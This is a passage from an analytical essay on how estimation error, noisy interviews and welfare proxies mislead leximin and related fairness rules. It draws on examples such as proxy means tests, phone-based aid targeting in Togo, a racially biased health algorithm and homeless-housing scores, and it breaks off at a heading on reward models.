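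With a fixed list of options, errors much smaller than the gaps between levels don't change which option leximin picks. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) shows that this can fail when there are infinitely many options. It studies a common method of finding the leximin option, which makes the lowest level as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A computer usually solves each step only to within some tolerance $\varepsilon$. In one of the paper's examples, the leximin option puts one person at 1 and everyone else at 0. But however small $\varepsilon$ is, there is also an option with one person at $-\varepsilon/2$, another at 0.5 and the rest at $\varepsilon/4$. The method picks this option because its lowest level is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible and its next levels are slightly higher, so the best-off person ends up at 0.5 instead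 of 1.

They also prove that the problem disappears if the options are all the possible mixtures of a finite number of plans. An agent has such a set when it can split a budget between programmes in any proportion and everyone's welfare changes proportionally. Small enough errors then have small effects, but the errors may have to be very small. For example, if the options are mixtures of (0.01, 0.01, 1) and (0, 0.67, 0.67), leximin picks the first, but a tolerance of 0.01 is enough to make the method pick the second.

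### Ignoring small differences

Henzinger and colleagues examine several remedies that ignore differences too small to matter, and they find problems with each.

Suppose an agent considers differences of up to 2 points insignificant. One natural rule rejects a plan if another plan is more than 2 points better at some rank and no more than 2 points worse at any lower rank. The next table adapts one of their examples to a 100-point scale.

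| Plan | Lowest level | Second-lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 62 |
| B | 1 | 58 |
| C | 2 | 54 |
| D | 3 | 50 |

The agent rejects D because C is 4 points better at the second rank and only 1 point worse at the bottom. For the same reason, it rejects C in favour of B, and B in favour of A. But D's lowest level is 3 points higher than A's, so the agent rejects A as well, and no plan is left. Each step from D to A reduces the lowest level by an insignificant amount, but the three steps together reduce it by a significant one.

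A step-by-step rule always selects at least one plan. The agent keeps every plan whose lowest level is within 2 points of the best, which leaves B, C and D. Of these, it keeps the plans whose second-lowest level is within 2 points of the best, which leaves only B. But the choice can then depend on plans the agent rejects. If D were not available, A's lowest level would be within 2 points of the best, and the agent would choose A. The rule therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions from which Sen derived leximin.

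Henzinger and colleagues also propose a more lenient rule that rejects a plan only if another plan is more than 2 points better at some rank and no worse at all at any lower rank. The rule never rejects leximin's choice, so at least one plan always remains. Here B, C and D all remain, and the agent has to choose among them in some other way.

Noise can change which option is picked under both the step-by-step rule and the lenient one. In another example adapted from the paper, the tolerance is 10 points and the agent has three plans.

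| Plan | Lowest level | Second-lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| E | 100 | 200 |
| F | 100.1 | 800 |
| G | 110 | 200 |

With these numbers, the step-by-step rule chooses F. If an error of 0.2 reduces F's lowest estimate to 99.9, F is more than 10 points below G and the agent discards it. The second-lowest level then falls from 800 to 200. The same error makes the lenient rule accept E, which it rejects when the estimates are exact. A tolerance only moves the point at which a tiny difference has a large effect, from a difference of zero to a difference of 10.

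A weaker guarantee still holds. If errors are at most $\delta$, any plan that the step-by-step rule selects from the estimates is one it could have selected from the true levels, using tolerances between $\varepsilon - 2\delta$ and $\varepsilon + 2\delta$ that may differ from plan to plan. A stricter rule would ensure that any plan it selects passes the lenient test on the true levels, but it may select nothing, like the rule that rejected plans A to D.

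Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, describe a similar difficulty with percentage errors. If leximin's choice gives three people levels of (1, 2, 3), the seemingly reasonable rule of accepting anything within 10 per cent of that would allow (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). This would be a terrible choice if lowering the bottom level to 0.9 made (0.9, 1,000, 1,000) possible. Requiring the second-lowest level to be within 10 per cent of 1,000 would exclude (1, 2, 3), leximin's own choice. Hartman and colleagues settle on a version of the lenient rule and give an algorithm that satisfies it. If each step is solved to within 10 per cent, the final result is within about 11 per cent by their definition, however many people there are. This handles errors in computing the answer, but not errors in the welfare figures.

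### Why an option's lowest estimate is too low

The examples so far involve a single unlucky error. Noise also has a systematic effect, even if every estimate is correct on average.

An option's lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for the person who is truly worst off. That person's estimate is correct on average, so the lowest estimate is, on average, at or below the true lowest level. The average is strictly below that level whenever someone else's estimate might be lower than the worst-off person's, and the gap grows with the number of people near the bottom.

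Suppose an agent must choose between two plans for a village of 100 people. Under the even plan, everyone has a welfare level of 50. Under the uneven plan, one person is at 45 and the other 99 are at 80. Leximin ranks the even plan higher because its lowest welfare level is 50 rather than 45. The agent has one forecast of each person's welfare under each plan, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10.

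Under the even plan, the lowest of the 100 forecasts averages about 25. Under the uneven plan, it averages about 44, because it usually belongs to the person at 45. The agent chooses the uneven plan about 97% of the time.

Better data eventually solves the problem, but the agent needs a lot of it. The next table shows the effect of the agent averaging several independent forecasts for each person.

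| Forecasts per person | Noise after averaging | Lowest estimate, even plan | Lowest estimate, uneven plan | Chance of choosing the even plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 44 | 3% |
| 4 | 5 | 37 | 45 | 8% |
| 25 | 2 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 47 | 45 | 99% |

With 25 forecasts per person, the agent might as well toss a coin.

Noise therefore counts against plans that treat people equally, and also against plans the agent knows little about. For example, if everyone in the village is now at 40, the agent might forecast life without any change with noise of 5. A new plan would raise everyone to 50, but its forecasts have noise of 10. The lowest estimate averages about 27 without the plan and 25 with it, so the agent will usually reject a plan that would make all 100 people better off.

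Nobody chose this apparent caution, and the agent has not judged the new plan risky for anyone. The apparent caution also depends on irrelevant facts, such as how many people are close to the bottom. If the village had only two people, the lowest estimates would average about 37 without the plan and 44 with it, and the agent would usually accept the plan.

### Choosing the highest of the lowest estimates

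An agent that follows leximin calculates each option's lowest estimate, then chooses the option for which that estimate is highest. This choice pushes the error in the opposite direction from taking the lowest estimate.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler 2006) shows that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is correct on average. This is the winner's curse applied to options instead of people.

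In Smith and Winkler's basic example, three options have the same true value and independent noise, and the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise on average. This gap, the decision-maker's disappointment, is smaller when one option is clearly the best. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler 2007) reports that a simulation error in the original paper had made the disappointment in such cases look too small. If the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21.

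For leximin, the net error depends on how many people are near the bottom of each option. Suppose an agent chooses between 30 plans for the village, each of which leaves one person at 45 and everyone else far above that. Each plan's lowest estimate is then the estimate for the person at 45. The highest of these 30 estimates will be about 65, which is 20 points too high.

If all 30 plans instead put everyone at 50, the lowest estimate for each plan averages 25, and the highest of these 30 lowest estimates is about 32. Choosing the plan with the highest one raises the estimate by 7 points, but it is still 18 points too low. If the agent adopts that plan and measures everyone again, it should expect a lowest estimate of about 25. It may then conclude that the plan has left some people badly off, although everyone is at 50, as they would have been under any of the plans.

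When the list includes plans of both kinds, these two effects reinforce each other. The agent tends to pass over plans under which many people share the lowest level, and to favour plans that leave one person far behind and happen to have an overoptimistic forecast for that person.

A similar problem arises when a model is trained on data. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, points out that researchers often have less data on marginalised groups, so a planner who adjusts a model to serve every group is more likely to fit the quirks of those groups' samples. The model may then look fair on the data used to build it but serve those groups badly afterwards. An egalitarian planner will therefore often overestimate welfare most for the groups it is most concerned about.

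### When the same error affects every option

The calculations above assume that a person's errors under different plans are unrelated, but often they are related. If an agent estimates each person's welfare from a single interview and then adds each plan's expected effects, or if people habitually understate their welfare, each person's error is the same under every plan.

If the agent knows each plan's effects exactly and all the error is in people's starting levels, it avoids some of its mistakes. In the village where everyone is at 40, the new plan adds 10 points to every estimate, including the lowest, so the agent always accepts it. More generally, the agent always prefers a plan that is better for everyone than another, and it never ranks one of several identical plans above the rest.

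But they don't help the agent choose between the even and uneven plans. If the error in each person's starting level has a standard deviation of 10, the agent still chooses the even plan only about 3 times in 100. To choose correctly, it must underestimate the person who would be at 45 under the uneven plan by enough that their estimate there is below everyone's estimate under the even plan. It doesn't matter whether the errors in the two plans are the same or independent, since the comparison is usually between two different people.

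More interviews will help only if the errors are noise. If the errors come from how people habitually answer, more interviews will make the agent more confident in the same wrong choice. A utilitarian agent wouldn't have this problem in either case, since constant errors don't affect its ranking.

### Does this count against leximin?

Estimation error can easily lead leximin to pick the wrong option. To judge whether this makes it a bad rule, we need to know whether other rules would do better with the same data.

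Independent noise causes far fewer mistakes when an agent adds up welfare than when it uses leximin. Suppose two plans for the village differ by 5 points in average welfare, just as the even and uneven plans differ by 5 points in their lowest levels. With one forecast per person and noise of 10, a utilitarian agent picks the plan with the higher average in about 9,998 of 10,000 cases, while an agent using leximin picks the plan with the higher minimum in only about 300.

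Errors in people's scales don't average out in this way, even with more data of the same kind. For example, a plan might raise 50 people by 2 points each and lower another 50 by 3 points each, so that the total falls by 50. If the people who gain report the same change in well-being as twice as large as the others do, their gains will look like 4 points each and the total will seem to rise by 50.

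Estimation error can also make a choice based on a sum depart from the planner's values. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies a planner who fits one predictive model for two groups and decides how much weight to give each group's errors. With limited data, the fitted model can favour one group more than the planner intended, as if the planner had chosen different weights.

Prioritarianism is a compromise between the two rules. It adds up people's welfare but gives a point of welfare less weight the better off its recipient is. It needs more information than level comparisons provide, but it counts everyone, so errors in the estimates partly cancel.

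How well they cancel depends on how much priority the rule gives to the worst off. The Kolm-Pollak rules, which rank options by $-\sum_i e^{-\gamma u_i}$, make this easy to calculate. If each estimate has normal noise with standard deviation $s$, then on average each person's term in the sum is too large by the same factor:

$$E\left[e^{-\gamma(w_i+e_i)}\right] = e^{-\gamma w_i} \times e^{\gamma^2 s^2/2}.$$

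A factor common to every person and every plan doesn't change the ranking, so when the noise is the same everywhere, these rules, unlike leximin, have no systematic bias against equal distributions. If one plan's forecasts are noisier, these rules treat everyone in that plan as worse off than they are. With $\gamma = 0.1$, noise of 10 has the same average effect as taking 5 points from each person.

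As $\gamma$ increases, the rules come closer to leximin. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the lowest and second-lowest levels in the option such a rule chooses are each at most $\ln(n)/\gamma$ below the corresponding level in leximin's choice, where $n$ is the number of people. Levels at higher ranks can remain much further from those in leximin's choice. The table gives this limit for 100 people, along with the standard error of the estimated sum when everyone is equally well off and the noise is 10.

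| $\gamma$ | Largest possible shortfall for the worst off | Standard error, as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 points | 13% |
| 0.2 | 23 points | 73% |
| 0.3 | 15 points | 900% |

A Kolm-Pollak rule prefers the even plan to the uneven one, as leximin does, only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.92. At that value, the sum is still right on average once the agent divides out the common factor, but only over an enormous number of repetitions. In any single set of forecasts, the few lowest estimates make up almost the whole sum, so the agent makes the same mistake as before. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the agent can estimate the sum quite accurately, but the rule itself prefers the uneven plan. An agent can reduce its exposure to noise by giving less priority to the worst off, but it will then sometimes leave them worse off than it needed to.

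Even a rule that gives the worst off only limited priority can be harder to estimate than the minimum. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example using Nash welfare, which for two groups is the square root of the product of their welfare levels. Everyone in one group has a good outcome, scored as 1. People in the other group have a 1 per cent chance of a good outcome and otherwise score 0, so that group's welfare level is 0.01 and Nash welfare is 0.1. A sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37 per cent chance of containing no good outcomes. The estimates of Nash welfare and the minimum are then both 0, which is wrong by 0.1 for Nash welfare but by only 0.01 for the minimum. If the rule can give the groups unequal weights, there is no limit to how large a sample the agent might need.

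Averaging over several ranks is another compromise. *Pessimistic Evaluation* suggests a smoothed leximin that compares the average of the lowest $k$ levels, then moves up one rank if they tie. This rule is leximin when $k = 1$ and the ordinary average when $k$ is the size of the population. Averaging partly cancels the noise, but the rule may pick a different option from leximin even when there is no noise. With $k = 10$, the even plan scores 50 and the uneven plan scores 76.5, so the rule picks the uneven plan.

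The same paper also finds these differences between rules when it ranks search engines by how well they answer a set of test queries, treating each query as a person. One system ranked 6th by average performance but 36th under leximin, and another rose from 31st to 9th. In one task, 83 per cent of systems tied on their worst query, usually because every system fails completely on at least one query. Leximin can still separate these systems by comparing their next-worst scores. When every score is either success or failure, leximin gives the same ranking as the average, because both then depend only on the number of failures.

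These calculations do not show that the sum is the right rule. The utilitarian agent reliably finds the plan with the higher total, but in the village that is the uneven plan, which a supporter of leximin thinks is wrong. The calculations do weaken the case for choosing leximin on the grounds that information is hard to obtain. Leximin needs fewer kinds of information than many rules, but it may need far more data of the kind it uses.

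### A standard for options or a method for choosing them

Supporters of leximin can reply that the rule states what makes one option better than another, not how to identify the better one. Utilitarians often say the same about their principle. A doctor who tried to calculate the total welfare produced by every prescription would do less good than one who followed sound medical practice, but total welfare could still be the right standard. Likewise, the even plan may be better than the uneven one, even if an agent that compares its lowest estimates will usually choose the uneven one.

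This is a good reply to the claim that noise refutes leximin, because noise changes what an agent believes about people's welfare, not how well off they are. But it doesn't address the older objection that leximin ignores the size of gains and losses, which applies even when the figures are exact. Henzinger and colleagues note that someone who trusted every number in their first example might still prefer (0, 1) to (0.01, 0.01).

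The reply also doesn't give the agent a procedure for choosing. Manski (2023) observes in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* that economists studying the best policy for a society usually assume a planner who knows enough to identify it. An agent that doesn't know enough needs a criterion it can calculate from its evidence, and leximin alone doesn't specify one.

One candidate method is to apply leximin to each person's expected level. This can lead the agent to choose an option it knows leximin would reject if applied to people's actual levels. Suppose either Ana or Ben is seriously ill, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the one. If it does nothing, the one who is ill will be at 0 and the other at 10. If it pays for a clinic, both will be at 4 whoever is ill. Each has an expected level of 5 without the clinic and 4 with it, so the agent does nothing. But the lowest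 level will then certainly be 0, when it could have been 4.

The agent avoids this mistake if it calculates the expected value of the lowest level instead, which is 0 without the clinic and 4 with it. But averaging requires more than knowing which levels are higher. Suppose one plan leaves the worst-off person at 4, and another is equally likely to leave them at 1 or at 8. The second plan has the higher average, 4.5 to 4. If we replace every level by its square root, which preserves their order, the first plan has the higher average, 2 to about 1.9. Leximin was attractive when welfare is hard to measure because it didn't need a precise scale, but it does need one once the agent averages over its uncertainty.

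Another approach is to compare options in pairs and choose whichever is more likely to be better according to leximin. This needs only the order of welfare levels, but it ignores the size of the differences between them, and its choices can form a cycle in which every option loses to another. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities, and the lowest levels under three plans are as follows.

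| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Plan R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

P is better than Q in two of the three possibilities, Q is better than R in two, and R is better than P in two. An agent that compares the plans in pairs therefore has no reason to settle on any of them.

The agent could also use a minimax-regret rule, which minimizes the largest possible regret. Regret here is the difference between the lowest level the agent could have achieved and the lowest level it does achieve. If errors are at most $\delta$, choosing the option whose lowest estimate is highest already keeps regret to at most $2\delta$. That guarantee is useful when $\delta$ is 0.01, but normal noise has no maximum. Among the 200 forecasts for the even and uneven plans, the largest error is typically about 30 points, which would only limit regret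 to 60 points.

Regret can also guide data collection. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) examines how many people from each group an experiment should include. If the planner cares about the worst-off group, and effects are equally easy to detect in every group, the experiment should include roughly the same number of people from each, however small some groups are in the population.

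An agent can rank options by a chosen percentile of the lowest welfare level. The 10th percentile, for example, is the level that the worst-off person has a 90 per cent chance of reaching. This ranking uses only the order of levels, so stretching the scale doesn't affect it, and it has no cycles because each option gets a single figure. But the choice of percentile can change the ranking. An agent that uses the 10th percentile would choose a plan that certainly leaves the worst-off person at 4 over one that leaves them at 1 or 8 with equal probability, and an agent that uses the 90th would choose the reverse. Leximin gives no reason to prefer either agent, because both would make the same choice if they knew everyone's welfare.

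## When a proxy points to the wrong people

Few programmes can afford to interview everyone they might help, so most predict people's welfare from a proxy such as housing or medical bills. These predictions tend to make the worst-off person look ordinary, whereas a noisy interview can make someone look much worse off than they are.

### Measuring welfare and predicting it

Suppose three people live in brick houses and three in mud houses. One agent interviews each person once. Another knows the average welfare for each type of house and uses that average as the estimate for everyone who lives in that type.

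| | House | True level | Interview | Prediction from house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brick | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Ben | Brick | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Chloe | Brick | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| Ines | Mud | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Karim | Mud | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Lena | Mud | 9 | 2 | 8 |

The interviews exaggerate the differences between people. The interview estimates have a standard deviation of 5.7, compared with 4.7 for the true levels. Lena has the lowest estimate because the interviewer called on a terrible day, although three people are worse off than she is. The predictions understate the differences, with a standard deviation of only 2. Ana is the worst off and Chloe the best off, but the predicted level for both is 12.

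The two kinds of estimate relate to the truth in opposite ways:

interview estimate = true level + error

true level = prediction + error

In the first equation, the error is unrelated to the true level, so the estimates vary more than the true levels. In the second, the error is unrelated to the prediction, so the predictions vary less than the true levels. The predictions here are right on average for each type of house and account for about 18 per cent of the variation in welfare, which is close to what Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues consider typical of current systems.

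With enough interviews, Lena's average would rise to 9 and Ana would rank last, but repeated visits to Ana's house will never distinguish her from Chloe.

Predictions also distort the choice between options. The lowest prediction is 8, but the true lowest level is Ana's, at 4. Suppose a plan takes 1 point from everyone in a brick house and gives 1 point to everyone in a mud house. The lowest prediction rises to 9, so leximin applied to the predictions favours the plan, even though Ana falls to 3.

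In larger populations, many people can have lower predicted welfare than the worst-off person. Suppose 1,000 people have normally distributed welfare, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the prediction errors are also normally distributed. The worst-off person's welfare is about 18. If the predictions account for half the variation in welfare, that person's predicted welfare will be around 34, and about 11 people will have lower predictions. If the predictions account for a fifth of the variation, it will be around 44, and about 70 people will have lower predictions.

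### How a proxy means test works

A proxy means test turns this kind of prediction into a rule for deciding who gets help. A government usually proceeds as follows:

1. It surveys a sample of households in detail, recording what they consume along with traits that are easy to check.
2. It uses regression, a method of fitting a formula to data, to work out how consumption varies with those traits. This gives each trait a weight.
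3. It collects the same traits, but not consumption, from every household that might qualify.
4. It applies the weights to get each household's score, and helps those below a cutoff.

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) give household size and the gender of the household's head as examples of such traits. The formula normally predicts the logarithm of consumption. With invented weights, it might be

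$$\log(\text{daily consumption per person}) = 1.2 - 0.1 \times \text{members} + 0.25 \times \text{brick walls},$$

where "brick walls" is 1 for a brick house and 0 otherwise. A family of seven in a mud house scores 0.5, which corresponds to $1.65 a day. A family of six in a brick house scores 0.85, or $2.34. If the cutoff is $2.15, only the first family qualifies. The second family's only earner may have lost her job last month, but her job is not in the formula.

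The score also measures the household as a whole. Brown and colleagues warn that household data may be a poor guide to how well individual members live. A widow who eats last in a comfortable home has the same score as her son, so leximin applied to these scores cannot give her priority over him.

### Who the tests miss

*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) compared several versions of the test using data from nine African countries. Standard tests helped to filter out people who were not poor but excluded many who were. This is consistent with the exclusion error of about 72 per cent that Yamin cites.

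The narrow spread of predictions alone can produce this pattern. If the poverty line in the six-person example is 7.5, Ana and Ines are poor, but nobody's prediction is below the line. The test therefore pays nobody, which avoids payments to people who are not poor but misses Ana and Ines.

A more realistic test still misses most of the poor. Suppose a fifth of the population is poor, the test accounts for half the variation in welfare, and welfare and the test's predictions are jointly normal. Only about 12 per cent of people will have predicted welfare below the poverty line. The test misses about 61 per cent of the poor, and a third of the people it selects are not poor. If the government instead helped the fifth of people with the lowest predictions, it would miss about 43 per cent of the poor, and the same share of recipients would not be poor.

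Brown and colleagues found that methods designed with poverty in mind generally did better. One is quantile regression, which can predict a low point in the range of consumption among similar households rather than the average. In the six-person example, the lowest level is 4 in the brick houses and 7 in the mud ones, so a score based on the bottom of each range would put Ana first, tied with Ben and Chloe, who live in the same kind of house. Even a better formula cannot separate people who share all the traits it uses.

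Neighbours might be able to identify poor people whom a proxy misses. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) compared three methods in 640 Indonesian villages. They used proxy means tests, meetings at which villagers ranked everyone from richest to poorest, and a combination of the two. They first defined the poor as people who consumed less than $2 a day, adjusted for purchasing power. By that definition, the community rankings and the combined method were somewhat less accurate than the proxy means test, but not by enough to make a significant difference to poverty in a typical programme.

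The researchers found that village elites steering money to their friends did not explain the result. The villagers seemed to mean something different by poverty. In an earlier version of the study, Alatas and colleagues report that the community results tracked villagers' rankings of one another and ratings of their own status more closely than spending per person. Villagers were also more satisfied with the recipient lists that the community methods produced.

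How to interpret the experiment therefore depends on what welfare is. If welfare is consumption, the formula was slightly better at finding the poor. If the villagers' idea of poverty is closer to the truth, some of their apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmark, and a formula that predicted consumption perfectly would repeat those errors.

### Phone records in Togo

When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of household poverty. It launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid recipients about $10 every two weeks through their mobile phones. At first it paid people around the capital who had declared an informal occupation when they registered to vote.

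Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped the government extend the programme to poorer rural areas, and they describe the work in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They used satellite images to estimate the wealth of small areas, then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers and trained a model to predict poverty from records of phone use. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.46 with the survey results, so the model accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

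The government had enough money to cover 29 per cent of people in the areas it chose. The table shows what share of the poorest 29 per cent each method would have missed in the rural programme and in a simulated national one.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records, with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons (small districts) | 67% | 52% |
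| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal occupation, as first used | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone model was the best method available for the rural programme, but it missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. The original occupation rule would have done worse than a lottery at reaching the poorest, although it was meant to help people who had lost work because of the lockdown.

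The rural figures may overstate or understate the phone model's accuracy. Researchers could not measure consumption in a phone survey, so they defined the poorest rural people by a proxy means test that accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. If that test places someone like Ana in the middle of the distribution, the figures don't count it as a success when the phone model finds her or as an error when it misses her. The national simulation avoids this problem because it uses consumption data from home visits. In that simulation, the proxy means test was clearly the most accurate method, as it was in the later comparison that also covered Bangladesh. But Aiken and colleagues warn that a real test would do worse than their freshly calibrated one, because its formula becomes less accurate over time.

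Phone-based models also become less accurate with age. When either the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 10 to 14 per cent, erasing nearly all of the advantage over choosing recipients by area. People without a phone could not receive Novissi payments, however poor they were.

### Medical bills in place of illness

Ana's prediction is wrong because her house does not reflect her circumstances, but predictions for people in brick houses are right on average. A proxy can also mislead in the same direction for a whole group, so that its members share a person-specific bias.

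Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found racial bias in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. This care includes dedicated nurses and more appointments for people with complex health needs. At the large academic hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

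The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their later medical records and insurance claims. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race. It was accurate by that measure, since Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, such as difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

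If two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $8,000 a year and the other's costs $6,200 because they have trouble getting care, ranking them by cost will make the second look healthier, even if the costs are forecast perfectly. An agent following leximin would then give the first patient priority and offer the second less care because they already had trouble getting it.

To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The model that predicted flare-ups was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The patients it ranked above the 97th percentile of risk accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with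 16.5 per cent for the model that predicted costs.

The study's best-known result comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the original algorithm's cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation shows how many sicker patients had missed the cutoff, but a hospital could not get the same result just by retraining the algorithm, because the swap used information about how ill patients turned out to be.

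Doctors made the final decisions, so they could correct the scores. The next table compares their choices with simulated alternatives for a programme of the same size.

| How the programme chooses patients | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar risk scores | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar risk scores | 26.9% |
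| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

The doctors corrected very little of the bias, so changing what a score predicts may reduce bias more than having people check the score.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, so patients who rarely see a doctor may be sicker than their records suggest. If Black patients get less care for the same illness, even the new target probably understates their need.

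### Ranking homeless people

Many American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) to decide who should get scarce housing first. Homeless people answer questions about their health, history and the risks they face, and receive a score based on their answers. A higher score means greater vulnerability, so the person with the highest score is treated as the worst off.

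The score depends on what people are willing to tell a stranger about drug use, violence or mental illness, which may vary from one interview to the next. Molly Brown, Camilla Cummings and colleagues (2018) studied its use in one Midwestern county and found problems with both its reliability (how consistent the scores are) and its validity (whether they reflect vulnerability). People's scores did not significantly predict whether they would return to homeless services.

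Even moderate unreliability can change who gets a home. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.6, and that two people's true scores are 2 points apart. The less vulnerable person will get the higher score about 23 per cent of the time. In a queue of several hundred people, many such pairs will be close to the point where the housing runs out.

OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the questionnaire, announced in 2020 that it would phase it out. That year Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced it with a model that uses administrative records. The model predicts how likely a person is to be jailed, stay in a psychiatric hospital or visit emergency departments often in the next 12 months if they remain homeless.

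This replaced a noisy measurement with a prediction. People no longer have to disclose a trauma to get a high score, and their score no longer depends on who interviews them. But the records measure contact with hospitals and jails, not suffering. A woman who avoids both because she is afraid of them can look safer than she is, for the same reason that the patients in Obermeyer's study looked healthier than they were.

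### When people can change the proxy

A proxy can also become less accurate because a programme uses it. Once a low score brings help, applicants have a reason to lower their scores, and officials may lower the scores for them. Aiken and colleagues make this point about ranking people by how much they spend on calls. The rule is easy to work out, so people could make fewer calls, or use a second phone, before the next round of payments. A model that combines hundreds of features of phone use is harder to manipulate, but it is harder for a rejected applicant to challenge.

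Local officials can manipulate a poverty score, as Colombia's experience shows. The government used a score based on household interviews by local authorities to decide who qualified for social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that some local politicians had timed the interviews around elections. Later, after the government released the scoring formula to local officials, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the cutoff, with many more households just below it, and therefore eligible, than just above it. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

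We would not expect real poverty to jump at a line that an administrator drew, so the break is strong evidence that people altered the scores. But it does not show which households' scores were altered. Some households just below the line really were that poor, and taking help away from everyone there would punish them for what others had done.

A rule with a cutoff rewards people only for scoring below it, so most cheating produces scores slightly under the line. Leximin has no cutoff and gives the most priority to the lowest score. When help is scarce, each applicant therefore gains by claiming to be worse off than everyone else, and people who report their circumstances honestly fall behind those who exaggerate.

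### The worst off and those who gain most

Even a perfect proxy for welfare would not show who benefits most from help. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* examines the difference between who is most deprived and who benefits most in a charity's cash transfer programme in rural Kenya. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing recipients by deprivation alone is unattractive by standard criteria unless the planner is "extremely redistributive".

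The researchers had data on 4,749 eligible households, and the programme had randomised who received money and when. They used machine learning to predict, from the same easily observed traits, how well each household would do without the transfer and how much the transfer would raise its consumption, assets or income. They then compared the more deprived half of households with the half that would gain most. These groups could overlap.

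In the 2022 working paper, Haushofer and colleagues found that the most deprived half consumed 45 per cent less per person than the half with the largest gains. But the transfer's effect on consumption was 64 per cent larger in the half that gained most. Households headed by young or old people were more likely to be deprived, while those headed by middle-aged people tended to gain more. Households that had applied for a loan in the previous year also tended to gain more, which suggests that some households had good uses for money but could not borrow it.

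Simpler prediction methods would have hidden part of this conflict. The households picked using ordinary regression were somewhat more deprived, but their predicted gains were far too high. A planner who relied on those predictions might have believed that the worst-off people were also the ones who would benefit most.

To weigh deprivation against gains, the researchers used a formula with the same form as the Kolm-Pollak rules, but with consumption in place of welfare. Over the range of weights that economists usually consider, the planner chose at least as many of the households that would gain most as of the most deprived households. Leximin lies outside that range because it gives unlimited priority to the worst off. Under leximin, a $1 gain for the worst-off household outweighs a $164 gain for a slightly better-off one, as long as their order stays the same.

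Supporters of leximin can accept these findings and still support the rule, since it was never meant to maximise gains. The study does estimate how much gain the rule gives up. It also shows that leximin's choices depend partly on the effects of help. If Ana is the worst off and a grant would raise her level from 4 to 4.1, leximin gives it to her. If she could not use the grant at all, her level would stay at 4 whoever received it, and leximin would give it to Ines, the second worst off, provided Ines could benefit. An agent therefore needs to know whether the worst-off person would gain anything, and a small error in estimating an effect close to zero can send the whole grant to someone else.

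When cash does little for the most deprived people, a different programme may be able to change the reason. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a government might give cash to those who can use it best while working to remove the barriers that keep others from benefiting, such as the limited market opportunities that migrants, minorities and households headed by women may face. An agent that can choose only who receives a fixed grant cannot remove those barriers, and its estimate of who would gain least may partly reflect the same disadvantages that made those people worst off.

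## Reward models as estimates of who is worst off

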